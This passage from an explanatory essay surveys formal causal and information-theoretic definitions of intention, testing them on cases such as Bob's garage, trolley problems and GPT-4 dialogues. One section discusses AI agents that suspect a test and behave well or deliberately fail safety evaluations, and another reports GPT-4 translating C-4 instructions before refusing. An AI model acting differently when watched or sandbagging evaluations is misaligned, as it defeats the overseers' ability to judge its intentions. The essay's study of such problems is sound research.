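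One way to bring in objectives is to choose what the sensors register. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a sensor that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. If the sensor registers only whether a collision happens, and we treat each whole policy as a single action, empowerment becomes very similar to the scope of agency. In the earlier example, empowerment would be about 0.53 bits on the dry road and 0.007 bits on the ice. But somebody has to choose the sensor, just as they have to choose the event when calculating the scope of agency.

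Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an agent's empowerment, measured over the whole history of states, limits how many bits an observer can learn from its behaviour about which goal it is pursuing. The behaviour of an agent with no empowerment therefore reveals nothing about its goals, which supports the decision by Cano Córdoba and colleagues to withhold a verdict when the scope of agency is low.

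High empowerment does not guarantee that an agent's behaviour will reveal its goal. Someone with the board of switches has 9 bits of empowerment, but if they care only about the four goals, their behaviour shows nothing about which one they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal. Even there, the state with the highest empowerment revealed the most about the person's goal only 58 per cent of the time.

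An agent can also reveal its goal without achieving it. Suppose a machine with two buttons gives people the drink they ask for 90 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. If someone crosses the wires, people get the other drink 90 per cent of the time. In both cases, an observer who knows the wiring learns 0.9 bits about which drink each person wanted, even though nobody gets that drink when the wires are crossed.

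*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a different quantity, *effective empowerment*, to indicate how capable an agent is. It is the mutual information between actions and later states, averaged over the states the agent encounters, under the agent's own policy instead of the policy that maximizes it. Because it depends on how the agent behaves, an agent that always did the same thing in the same state would score 0, however much influence it had. Bob, who would burn his garage every time he was in the same position, would have an effective empowerment of 0 at the moment he lit the fire.

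### Five features of intentional action

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action* (2026), use information theory to measure whether an agent's behaviour is intentional at all. Drawing on neuroscience, they select five features that they think observers can measure without knowing anything about the agent's goals or beliefs:

| Feature | What it measures | Value expected for intentional action |
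|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Uncertainty about the next action, given current events | High |
| Control | How far events made the agent's action less likely than usual | Several such events |
| Memory | Information that past actions give about the next one | High |
| Endogeny | Information that any single event adds about the next action, given the previous one | Close to zero |
| Complexity | Information that events give together but not separately | High |

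One example of control is someone who notices a $20 note on the way to work. Suppose this person keeps walking 90 per cent of the time in general, but only 30 per cent of the time when there is money on the ground. If they walk past the note, the measure is −log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.9), or about 1.58 bits of resistance to distraction. To illustrate complexity, suppose someone goes to a party if exactly one of two friends is going, and each friend independently has an even chance of going. Knowing whether one friend is going does not help to predict what this person will do, but knowing about both makes the prediction certain.

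Pandžić and colleagues do not consider any of the features sufficient on its own. Someone who chooses actions by rolling a die has high conflict, but this does not make each choice intentional. Even three features together can be misleading. A light that blinks on and off regardless of its surroundings would score well on conflict, memory and endogeny, since its last state predicts its next one and outside events do not.

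Some of the measures also give odd results. Someone so determined to get to work that they never stop for money would score 0 for control, because seeing money does not make them less likely to keep walking. Conflict and complexity can also trade off against each other. If current events completely determine whether someone goes to the party, complexity is high but conflict is zero. To score well on both, the agent's choices must depend partly on earlier events or remain somewhat unpredictable.

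Pandžić and colleagues have not yet tested their account, but they predict how four kinds of artificial agent would score. They expect memory, endogeny and complexity to be highest for agents that plan using a model of the world, lower for agents that learn without one, and lowest for agents that act randomly or by reflex. The prediction about endogeny appears to be wrong for random agents, because their definition of endogeny requires that no event give information about what the agent will do next, and a random agent meets that requirement.

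The account also leaves out the outcomes of an action. Its variables are the agent's actions and the events the agent responds to, and Pandžić and colleagues say that their definitions are largely neutral about the content of goals and plans. If an observer could record enough of Bob's behaviour to estimate the probabilities, the measures might one day help to show that he set fire to his garage intentionally, but they could not show whether he did it for the insurance money or to destroy Alice's car.

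## Can an observer infer intentions from behaviour?

An observer who doesn't know what Bob values could still investigate why he burns his garage by arranging for the insurer to pay him anyway and seeing whether he still lights the fire. Ward and colleagues base a second definition of intention on this kind of experiment. Their subjective definition requires knowing the agent's utilities and its model of the world, whereas this one requires knowing only how the agent behaves when certain outcomes are guaranteed.

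### Guaranteeing an outcome

A *policy oracle* represents the agent as a function from any intervention on a causal model to the policy the agent would follow under it. An agent has a *behavioural intention* to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change its policy. As in the subjective definition, the outcome may be part of a larger set, the guarantee may apply in only some settings, and the set must contain nothing superfluous.

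Bob would not light the fire if he were guaranteed the insurance money anyway, but he would still light it if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore has a behavioural intention to get the money but not to destroy the car. The observer can work this out without knowing how much he values the payment or the garage.

But Bob has to know about the guarantee. If the insurer secretly decides to pay him whatever happens, he will burn the garage as before, and the observer will wrongly conclude that he was not after the money.

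### When behaviour reveals the agent's reasons

Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural and subjective intention coincide under two conditions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention. It must also change its policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

The proof relies on the fact that guaranteeing a policy's effects does not change its value. Burning the garage is worth 20 to Bob whether or not the payments it would bring are guaranteed. So if an optimal agent switches to another policy after the guarantee, that policy must be worth at least as much as the original one, which is what the subjective definition requires. Conversely, if the guarantee makes the other policy worth more, an optimal agent has to switch.

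If the agent doesn't act optimally, the test can give both false negatives and false positives. Bob might burn the garage despite a guaranteed payment because he has already bought the petrol and doesn't stop to think. He might also hear that Alice's car is going to be scrapped, take this as a bad omen and call off the fire, although he would still gain 20 from burning the garage. He would then have a behavioural intention to destroy her car.

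The condition about strict gains deals with ties. If Bob's garage were worthless, he would be indifferent between burning it and getting the same payments without a fire. By the subjective definition he intends the payment, but he might burn the garage even if the payment were guaranteed, and the behavioural test would then miss his intention. The proof avoids this by treating one policy as a default that the agent abandons only to gain something. If Bob's default is to leave the garage alone, he won't burn it when the two options are equally good.

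These conditions may still not be enough when the agent has more than two options. Compared with doing nothing, Daniel, the philanthropist, subjectively intends to support both schools and clinics. But guaranteeing support for the schools would be enough to make him switch to his other programme, so the minimality condition excludes the clinics, and he has no behavioural intention to support them. The published proof does not check the minimality condition when it goes from subjective to behavioural intention, so it misses this case. An observer could avoid the problem by offering Daniel only two options at a time.

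### What a robust agent must have learned

The observer intervenes on the actual world, but an agent's intentions depend on what it believes about the world. Ward and colleagues connect the two with a theorem from Richens and Everitt's *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). According to the theorem, any agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of that environment. For optimal agents the model is exact, except in rare cases where the parameters happen to cancel out.

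The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose that taking an umbrella is worth 1 to an agent if it rains and −1 if it does not, and leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0. The agent will take it if the chance of rain is above 0.5. An experimenter who can prevent rain announces that they will do so with probability *q* and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent stops taking the umbrella when *q* reaches 0.375, it must put the natural chance of rain at 0.8, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Repeating the experiment with the clouds held fixed would reveal how the agent expects clouds to affect rain.

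This theorem gives only limited support to the behavioural test. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's utility function is known, but the test is meant to work without that knowledge. They also consider only decisions that do not affect utility through the environment, such as taking an umbrella, which does not change the weather. However, an agent can intend an outcome only if there is a path from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases.

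Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. Their agents receive goals, such as a series of states to reach in order, and succeed almost as often as the best possible agent. An observer can offer such an agent a series of choices between goals and use its choices to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent is optimal for goals with up to 51 steps, the error is at most √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, this limit rises to about 0.14. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment. But Richens and colleagues also proved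 that if an agent is only good at achieving immediate outcomes, an observer may learn nothing useful about these probabilities from its choices.

An observer might hope to skip the experiments and predict from an agent's past behaviour how it would respond to a guarantee. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show why this can fail. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each affects ordinary patients. Two different causal models fit everything it knows, including how blood pressure and recovery go together. The table gives the chance of a good result that follows from each model:

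| Patients | Causal model | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Either | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| On a second drug that fixes their blood pressure | First | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| On a second drug that fixes their blood pressure | Second | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The AI would choose treatment B for ordinary patients whichever model it had learned, so watching it treat them would not reveal which treatment it would choose for patients on the second drug. Similarly, if an observer has only seen Bob in situations where he needs a fire to get the money, the observer may have to guarantee the payment to find out what Bob would do when he doesn't need one.

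### The coin and the banana

Ward and colleagues first applied their test to earlier experiments by Lauro Langosco and others with *CoinRun*, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters later put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with the coin in many different places, did not head for the end when the coin was in front of it, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

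Both conclusions are plausible, but the tests are only approximate. An agent that still has to pick up a coin does not yet have it, so a better test would give the agent the coin at the start. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not test every set of outcomes, so the first agent's behaviour shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for running to the end. It could still have been one of several reasons.

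Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In one dialogue, a user thinks they are having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 recommends aspirin if they are not allergic to it. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

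In another dialogue, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit and invited the user to guess. It agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting at bananas if the user had suggested an apple. In a further version, GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then moved on to "banana" once the user had done so.

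The banana dialogues are a useful check because the researchers had chosen the goal, and the test identified it. The apple version was also a control, showing that GPT-4 did not stop hinting just because the user named a fruit. The heart attack dialogue had no such control, so another remark about the user's situation might also have changed the advice.

All of these were single dialogues. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and small changes in wording can also affect its answers. Ward and colleagues counted a difference in meaning as a change of policy, so they had to judge which differences were large enough to count. A statistical study would have to run each version many times and compare how often the model gave each kind of answer.

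### The translation that GPT-4 refused

Ward and colleagues found the result of one dialogue troubling. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user made the same request but added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions intending to teach the user to make explosives.

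Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. One is that GPT-4 did not recognise what the instructions were for until it read the added sentence. Its subjective model therefore differed from the observer's, as in the case of Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian he ran over was his uncle. If so, the definition gives the wrong answer, because GPT-4 did not intend to teach anyone to make explosives.

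On the other interpretation, GPT-4 understood the instructions from the start. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and harmless, and the explicit mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. If so, Ward and colleagues think the definition may be right, and GPT-4 may have intended the user to learn how to make C-4.

However, the second interpretation does not seem to show that the test works. If GPT-4 had translated the instructions to teach the user, learning that the user already knew them would have made the translation pointless. On this interpretation, GPT-4 instead refused because the added sentence made the translation seem more harmful, which did not necessarily remove its original reason to translate. An agent whose priorities shift with the wording also fails to maximise a single utility function under every intervention, so the equivalence theorem does not apply to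 it.

It could have helped to run a control in which the user said that the instructions were for C-4 and that they did *not* know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the explanation would probably be the mention of C-4 rather than the user's existing knowledge. This would not show whether the mention had changed GPT-4's beliefs or its priorities. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes this as a general problem with language models. We can often work out an animal's beliefs from its behaviour because we know roughly what it wants, such as food, but we may be unsure about both what a language model believes and what it wants.

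### Keys without doors

More recent experiments have repeated their tests many times. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with publicly available weights. The model had to move through a grid, one square at a time, to reach a goal. In one version, it needed a key to open a locked door that blocked the way, and it collected the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, it collected the key in only 17 per cent of runs.

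Removing the door amounts to a test of behavioural intention, although the researchers do not present it this way. The key served to open a route to the goal. When the route was already open, the model usually ignored the key, which is good evidence that it had been collecting the key to get through the door.

The runs in which the model still headed for the key are harder to interpret. Of its moves off the shortest route to the goal, 75 per cent were towards the useless key. Arghal and colleagues also built grids with two equally short routes and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, compared with about half if it had no preference between the routes. The researchers suggest that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

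The model may have had a slight attraction to keys in addition to the goal it was given. But choosing between equal routes takes no extra steps, so even a very weak habit could determine the choice. The detours in the version without a door are better evidence of an attraction because each one used up steps.

Arghal and colleagues also tried to find out what the model believed. They trained a separate program to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, which it did with around 70 per cent accuracy. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model often pursued its goal sensibly but was mistaken about where things were. Some of these matches must be coincidence, however, because the model had only four possible moves.

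In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how well the same model's actions fit its beliefs. They reconstructed its beliefs from its internal activity and estimated from its choices how much it valued each position. For each of 3,194 decisions, they calculated how much better the best move would have been than the move the model made, judged by these beliefs and values. This gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning first and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

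These results suggest that the model is far from robustly optimal. If it can walk into a wall it knows about, it can also fail to change its behaviour when it knows an outcome is guaranteed. Repeating the test would average out random lapses but not systematic ones. However, part of the measured gap may be due to poor estimates. On new positions, the estimated values predicted only 45.2 per cent of the model's moves after reasoning and 29.2 per cent without it, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing.

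Another approach is to ask the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted a word the model had not chosen into its answer, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But in experiments with Claude Opus 4.1, when they also inserted the corresponding concept into the model's earlier internal activity, it said it had used the word on purpose. Its answer depended partly on that earlier activity, not just on the text of the conversation. This is evidence about whether the model meant to say the word, but not about what it was trying to achieve by saying it.

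### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently because it knows it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with bad goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, if doing so served those goals. Either would undermine an attempt to infer the system's intentions from its behaviour in the test.

An observer can infer the wrong intention if the guarantee itself arouses suspicion. Suppose a stranger tells Bob that Alice's car is going to be destroyed that night whatever he does. Bob still expects to gain 20 from burning his garage, but the odd message makes him think there is a 30 per cent chance that the police are watching him. He would lose 100 if caught, so burning the garage is now worth 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −10, and he stays at home. The observer sees that Bob changed his behaviour when the car's destruction was guaranteed, and wrongly concludes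 that he had been trying to destroy it.

Bob may instead be suspicious from the start. He then leaves the garage alone whether or not he is guaranteed the payment, so the observer finds no intention to get the money, even though Bob would burn the garage as soon as he thought nobody was watching.

An observer can reduce the first problem by making the control as suspicious as the test. For example, the stranger might tell Bob on another occasion that a neighbour's fence will be destroyed. If this also keeps Bob at home, the car was probably not the reason. But this kind of comparison doesn't help if Bob behaves well throughout. The observer would need evidence from occasions when Bob did not suspect a test, or evidence about Bob's beliefs that did not come from his behaviour.

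### The heater and the cigarette

Compagno and Zennaro instead infer intentions using two copies of a causal model, the first without the agent's action and the second with it. They call the pair a *structural final model*, where "final" refers to an end or purpose. In this model, an intention is the dependence of the action in the second copy on an outcome in the first. They follow Anscombe in denying that the intention is a further cause.

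They assume that the agent knows the true causal graph and that it acts quickly compared with changes in the background factors. The second assumption lets both copies share the same background factors. If the weather changed while someone was walking over to the heater, they might no longer have a reason to turn it on.

In their heater example, warm weather and a heater each add 1 to a room's temperature. In their simulation, the weather is equally likely to be warm or cold, and without an agent the heater is equally likely to be on or off. An agent then turns the heater on if the room would otherwise have a temperature of 0, and turns it off in all other cases:

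| Weather | Heater without the agent | Temperature without the agent | Heater with the agent | Temperature with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Off | 0 | On | 1 |
| Cold | On | 1 | Off | 0 |
| Warm | Off | 1 | Off | 1 |
| Warm | On | 2 | Off | 1 |

Without the agent, the heater's state is independent of the weather, but with the agent, the heater is on in half of the cold cases and none of the warm ones. Compagno and Zennaro treat this unexpected correlation as a sign that an agent has intervened. They confirmed on 10,000 simulated cases that a standard statistical test can detect the correlation.

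The inference depends on the accuracy of the causal graph. If the heater had an outdoor sensor that the observer did not know about, the same correlation would appear without anyone touching the heater. A thermostat would produce a similar pattern. Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, accepts that researchers cannot use final models to establish whether something is an action and have to decide this independently. An agent can also escape detection by acting at random, or by doing exactly what the system would have done without it.

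In the second row of the table, the weather is cold, but the heater would have come on by itself and warmed the room. The simulated agent sees this, so it turns the heater off and makes the room cold. Compagno and Zennaro do not require agents to be sensible, but this is strange behaviour for an agent that is supposed to want a warm room. The problem disappears if the heater never comes on by itself, as in the small data set they use to introduce the example. Only the first and third rows are then possible, and the room is always warm.

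One proposed test of whether a person smokes for the pleasure or the lung damage is to change each effect separately and see whether the person still smokes. In a simulation of this test, the agent smokes if its pleasure in the first copy of the model is above 1, which the equations imply happens about 60 per cent of the time. Setting the damage to 0 doesn't change how often the agent smokes, but if the pleasure is set to 0, it never smokes. By this test, the agent smokes for pleasure.

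But their equations imply that if we set the pleasure to 2, the agent would smoke every time. Someone who smokes to get pleasure should have less reason to smoke if they will have the pleasure anyway. The simulated agent behaves more like someone who lights a cigarette when already in a good mood. The experiment therefore shows that pleasure affects whether the agent smokes, but not that the agent smokes to get it. To show that, an observer would also have to guarantee the pleasure without the cigarette, as Ward and colleagues' test requires.

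Compagno gives the example of a fireplace. To test whether people light fires for heat, he suggests checking whether they still light them in summer, when the room is already warm. To test whether they light them for light, we can compare bright and dark rooms at the same temperature. Because summer guarantees a warm room, nobody has to stage an experiment that might make people suspicious.

Effects along the same causal chain are harder to separate. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, imagines that playing sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which helps them live longer. Sport also wins some of them medals. An observer may think that people play to get fit when they really want to lose weight, live longer or win medals. Banning them from competitions would test whether they want medals. Guaranteeing the other effects can help to tell those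 aims apart. If someone has only one aim, and would stop playing if guaranteed fitness but not if guaranteed only a longer life, then their aim is fitness. If the guarantee of a longer life would also make them stop, they wanted fitness only as a means to living longer.

### Do earlier models create causal loops?

Compagno and Zennaro object that earlier models create causal loops. For example, if a model treats an intention as an ordinary variable, the temperature of a room can affect someone's intention, which affects the heater, which in turn affects the temperature.

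Ward and colleagues' model, which they also criticise, has no such loop. Its graph must be acyclic and has no variable for the intention. Bob's decision depends on the payment only in that we compare what each policy would be worth to him. Guaranteeing an outcome in chosen settings adds arrows to the graph, but they come from background factors, which have no causes within the model.

Compagno also argues that an intention could not be a mental cause, because it would have to respond to its own effects. But Bob responds to his *belief* that a fire will bring him money, which he holds before he lights the fire. If his insurance has lapsed without his noticing, he still burns the garage, even though there will be no payment to respond to. So one can agree with Davidson that reasons are causes without accepting that causes can follow their effects. Structural final models avoid a loop in a similar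 way, since the agent responds to the temperature the room would have had, not the one it ends up with.

A more important difference is that the agent in a structural final model responds only to what would happen if it did nothing. Suppose that Bob's insurance status is one of the background factors and that he knows whether he is insured. Without a fire he gets no payment in either case, so if his action depended only on what he would be paid without a fire, he would have to make the same choice whether or not he was insured. Ward and colleagues' model also takes into account what he would get by burning the garage, so it correctly predicts that he would burn it only if he was insured.

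## Where do the definitions give doubtful verdicts?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition and Ward and colleagues' 2024 definition both depend on whether an agent would still have a reason to act if the outcome were guaranteed. This test works well for Bob's garage but gives odder results when one outcome causes another, when an outcome was going to happen anyway, or when an outcome comes about in a way nobody planned.

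### Wanting good grades and a job

A student can study for an exam or not. Studying gets her good grades, and the grades get her a job. In this example, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers, the grades and the job are each worth 10 to her and studying costs 1, so studying is worth 19. Not studying would be worth less, unless she could count on some of the results:

| Assured without studying | What she gets | Value |
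|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Neither | 0 |
| Good grades | Grades, and therefore the job | 20 |
| The job | The job only | 10 |
| Both | Both | 20 |

Guaranteed good grades would be enough on their own to stop her studying, but a guaranteed job would not. The minimality condition excludes the pair, so the 2018 definition implies that she intends to get good grades but not to get a job.

The problem arises because she values the grades for their own sake. If she didn't, studying would be worth 9, and assuring either the grades or the job would give her 10, so she would intend both. With these equations, the job counts as intended only if the grades' own value is no greater than the utility she loses by studying. It is strange that valuing good grades more should stop her from aiming at a job.

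Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, and letting her value that instead of the grades. Assuring the accomplishment and the job together is then worth 20, and assuring either alone is worth 10. The pair is minimal, so she intends both. She still intends the grades, since they produce both. This is the right answer, but the accomplishment always has the same value as the grades, so a modeller could not tell from any record of her results that the extra variable was needed.

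If nothing is left to chance, there is only one setting, so the 2024 definition gives the same verdict as the 2018 one. An irrelevant chance event can make the verdicts differ. Suppose there is an 8 per cent chance of rain on the day of the exam, and that rain affects nothing. Guaranteeing good grades only in dry weather makes not studying worth 0.92 × 20 = 18.4, just short of 19. Guaranteeing the job in wet weather adds 0.08 × 10 = 0.8, for a total of 19.2. Neither guarantee is enough alone, so the combination is minimal. The student therefore intends to get the job if it rains but not if it stays dry. Bob's claims assessors caused a similar problem, because there too the cost of acting meant that the minimality condition could leave out a rare setting.

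### The person on the looped track

In the looped trolley case, the side track rejoins the main one, and the five people survive only because the trolley hits the one person on the loop. Suppose the agent's utility falls by 10 for each death and by 1 for throwing the switch. Throwing the switch then has a utility of −11, and leaving it alone has a utility of −50.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first use separate variables for the trolley hitting the person and for the two effects of the hit, the person dying and the trolley stopping. If the hit were going to happen anyway, the agent could leave the switch alone and lose only 10. If only the death were assured and the agent left the switch alone, the trolley would still kill the five, and the agent would lose 60. The agent therefore intends the trolley to hit the person but does not intend the person to die.

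Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then remove the variable for the hit, so that the death itself stops the trolley. Assuring the death now reduces the agent's loss to 10, so the agent intends it. The agent wants the same things and throws the same switch in both models. The 2024 definition also gives different verdicts for the two models, since nothing in them is random. They accept that intention depends on the choice of variables, and suggest that the second model suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the person without killing them.

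Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*, and it is a difficulty for the doctrine of double effect, which allows some harmful actions only if the agent does not intend the harm as an end or as a means. Philippa Foot discussed cave explorers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit. If they blow him to pieces with dynamite, they might claim that they intended only to clear the exit and would have been delighted if he had survived. Nobody would accept this excuse, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it, because clearing the exit and killing the man are different results.

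In a causal model, the problem of closeness becomes a question of which variables to separate, but the causal framework doesn't settle which ones. Separating whatever the agent can imagine separately would favour imaginative killers. Suppose a gangster shoots a witness in the head to stop him testifying. If the gangster thinks of the brain damage as causing both the witness's silence and his death, he counts as intending the damage and the silence but not the death. A less reflective gangster, who thinks only that death will silence the witness, counts as intending to kill.

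We might instead separate two outcomes only if the agent thought there was a real chance of getting one without the other. This would merge the brain damage with the death, as we want. But Bob was certain that burning his garage would also destroy Alice's car, so the rule would merge those outcomes too and count him as intending both. A rule that merges the gangster's two outcomes therefore seems likely to count ordinary side effects as intended.

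The definition is more reliable when the death serves a purpose for the agent that the hit does not. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider an agent who diverts the trolley onto an ordinary side track, where the one person is planning to blow up ten others. With the same utilities as before, throwing the switch is worth −11 and leaving it alone is worth −150. If the five were certain to survive, leaving the switch alone would still result in ten deaths, and if the bomber were certain to die, it would still result in six. If both were certain, leaving it alone would be worth −10, which is better than −11, so the agent intends both to save the five and to kill the bomber.

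### A killer with a backup

Harry Frankfurt devised a case to show that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Jones poisons Smith's drink, and Smith dies. Jones does not know that Black also wants Smith dead. If Jones had not used the poison, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith.

Suppose that Smith's death is worth 100 to Jones, that poisoning him costs 1, and that Jones would not mind shooting him. Poisoning Smith is then worth 99. If Jones thinks Smith will die anyway with probability *b*, not poisoning him is worth 100 × *b*. When *b* is below 0.99, Jones prefers to use the poison, and he would have no reason to use it if Smith's death were assured, so he intends Smith to die. If we calculate his degree of blameworthiness from the same probabilities, it is 1 − *b*, the amount by which he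 made the death more likely. At *b* = 0.98, he fully intends to kill Smith, but his blameworthiness is only 0.02.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner remark that if the backup is certain to work, Jones has a blameworthiness of 0 "although he intends to kill him". With the numbers above, the remark does not fit their definition. If Jones were certain that Smith would die anyway, he would not bother to poison him. If poisoning were no trouble, Jones would be indifferent between poisoning Smith and not, and the definition would imply that he intended no outcome by using the poison, because the inequality would hold even with no outcome assured.

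But the remark does fit if Jones has some reason to prefer poison to a gun. Suppose shooting Smith would cost him 20, and he is certain that Black would persuade him to do it:

| Assured if Jones does not use poison | What happens | Value to Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | He shoots Smith | 80 |
| Smith dies | He shoots Smith | 80 |
| Jones does not shoot | Smith lives | 0 |
| Both | Smith dies without Jones shooting him | 100 |

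Poisoning is still worth 99, so only the pair removes Jones's reason. He intends both to avoid shooting Smith and to bring about Smith's death. This seems right, since he uses the poison to kill Smith without having to shoot him. The 2024 definition gives the same verdict, although Ward and colleagues infer from it that nobody intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same under every policy. Nadia, who visited a cat that her neighbour would have fed, was an earlier exception to that inference.

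The result is stranger when the motive is revenge. Suppose another assassin will certainly kill Smith if Jones does not, and Jones wants only to be the one who kills him. If the model has separate variables for whether Jones is the killer and whether Smith dies, Jones would get everything he wants from a guarantee that he is the killer and nothing from a guarantee that Smith dies. The definitions therefore imply that he intends to be Smith's killer but does not intend Smith to die. Jones cannot be Smith's killer unless Smith dies, so this is another version of the problem of closeness.

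### The nephew and the wild pigs

In an example from Chisholm, Louis sets out to murder his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis did not intend to run over the pedestrian, because he thought it extremely unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle and would have preferred not to hit anyone.

The 2018 definition's verdict, like Ward and colleagues', depends on what Louis believed and wanted, not on his loss of control of the car. Suppose he thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the pedestrian is his uncle, whose death has a utility of 100 for him. If running someone over has a utility of −50 for him, the expected utility of doing it is 0.1 − 50 = −49.9, which is worse than swerving, so he did not intend it. If he is so callous that running someone over has a utility of only −0.05, the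 expected utility is 0.05, which is better than swerving. The definition then implies that he ran the pedestrian over intentionally, and did so to kill his uncle. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could avoid this by treating Louis as having no alternative once his nerves took over, as they do with Davidson's climber, but then the modeller would have decided whether he acted intentionally before applying the definition.

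That solution does not work for Davidson's marksman, because he chose to fire. His shot missed the victim but set off a stampede of wild pigs that killed the victim. Under the 2018 definition, he correctly counts as having fired with the intention of bringing about the death.

The 2024 definition also has a test for whether he intentionally caused the death in the setting that occurred. If he never thought of the pigs, his subjective model contains no setting in which a miss kills anyone, so he did not intentionally cause the death. Suppose instead that he thinks he has a 0.6 chance of hitting his victim and a 0.01 chance of missing and starting a fatal stampede. The death adds 100 to his utility. If firing subtracts 10, its expected utility is 61 − 10 = 51. If the death were guaranteed only in the settings where he would hit, not firing would have an expected utility of 60, so he would have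 no reason to fire. The minimality condition therefore excludes the stampede setting, and he does not intentionally cause the death by pigs. If firing subtracts only 0.5, its expected utility is 60.5, which is more than 60. The guarantee would then have to cover the stampede setting as well, so he does intentionally cause that death.

It is absurd for the verdict to depend on the price of ammunition. The definition compares the values of outcomes regardless of how they come about. The intention quotient and the behavioural test also leave out how an outcome comes about, because the quotient uses only the probability of the death and the test uses only changes in the agent's policy.

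A defender could reply that deviant causal chains are a problem for theories of intentional action, not for theories of the intention with which someone acts. The marksman fired in order to kill, and Louis set out in order to kill. Deciding whether either of them killed *intentionally* requires something more, like Mele and Moser's conditions about plans and reliable control. This is a good defence of the 2018 definition of intending to bring about an outcome, which describes what the agent is aiming for and applies before anyone knows what will happen. It is less convincing for Ward and colleagues, who define what an agent *intentionally causes* in a particular setting, because that seems very close to asking whether the marksman killed intentionally.

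The definitions could also require that the agent's intended means occur. The marksman meant the bullet to hit his victim, but it missed, so he would not count as intentionally causing the death. But it would be difficult to decide how precisely to describe the means. A basketball player may plan for the ball to drop straight through the hoop but score off the rim instead. Most people would still say that the player scored intentionally.

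Lawyers can deal with some cases where a result comes about in an unplanned way by asking whether the defendant caused the result, rather than whether they intended it. Ashton notes that another person's voluntary act can break the legal chain of causation. For example, if a bystander took advantage of the confusion to kill the victim, the marksman might not have legally caused the death. Ashton leaves this rule out of the proposed definitions because it is hard to express in a causal framework.

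### Seven legal requirements

Computer scientists have begun to discuss intent with lawyers directly. Halpern and Friedenberg (2025) presented *Intents in Actions* at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law in Chicago. The most explicit standard for comparing formal definitions with the law is Ashton's list of requirements. An early version had twelve, and Ward and colleagues discuss seven from the version that Ashton published in 2022:

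| Requirement | 2018 definition | 2024 definition |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result | Partly, because the agent may be unable to influence the result | Yes |
| The result need not be likely | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's own beliefs determine what it could foresee | Yes | Yes |
| Intent must not depend on success | Yes | Only if we consider settings other than the one that occurred |
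| Anyone who intends an end also intends the necessary means | Yes, in the standard cases | Yes, in the standard cases |
| Side effects can be obliquely intended | No | No |
| Intending future results requires commitment | No | Weakly |

Ward and colleagues claim that their definition meets every requirement except the one about side effects. This claim is slightly overstated, because the definition handles the doctor's failed operation only indirectly and does not explain why an agent should stick to its policy.

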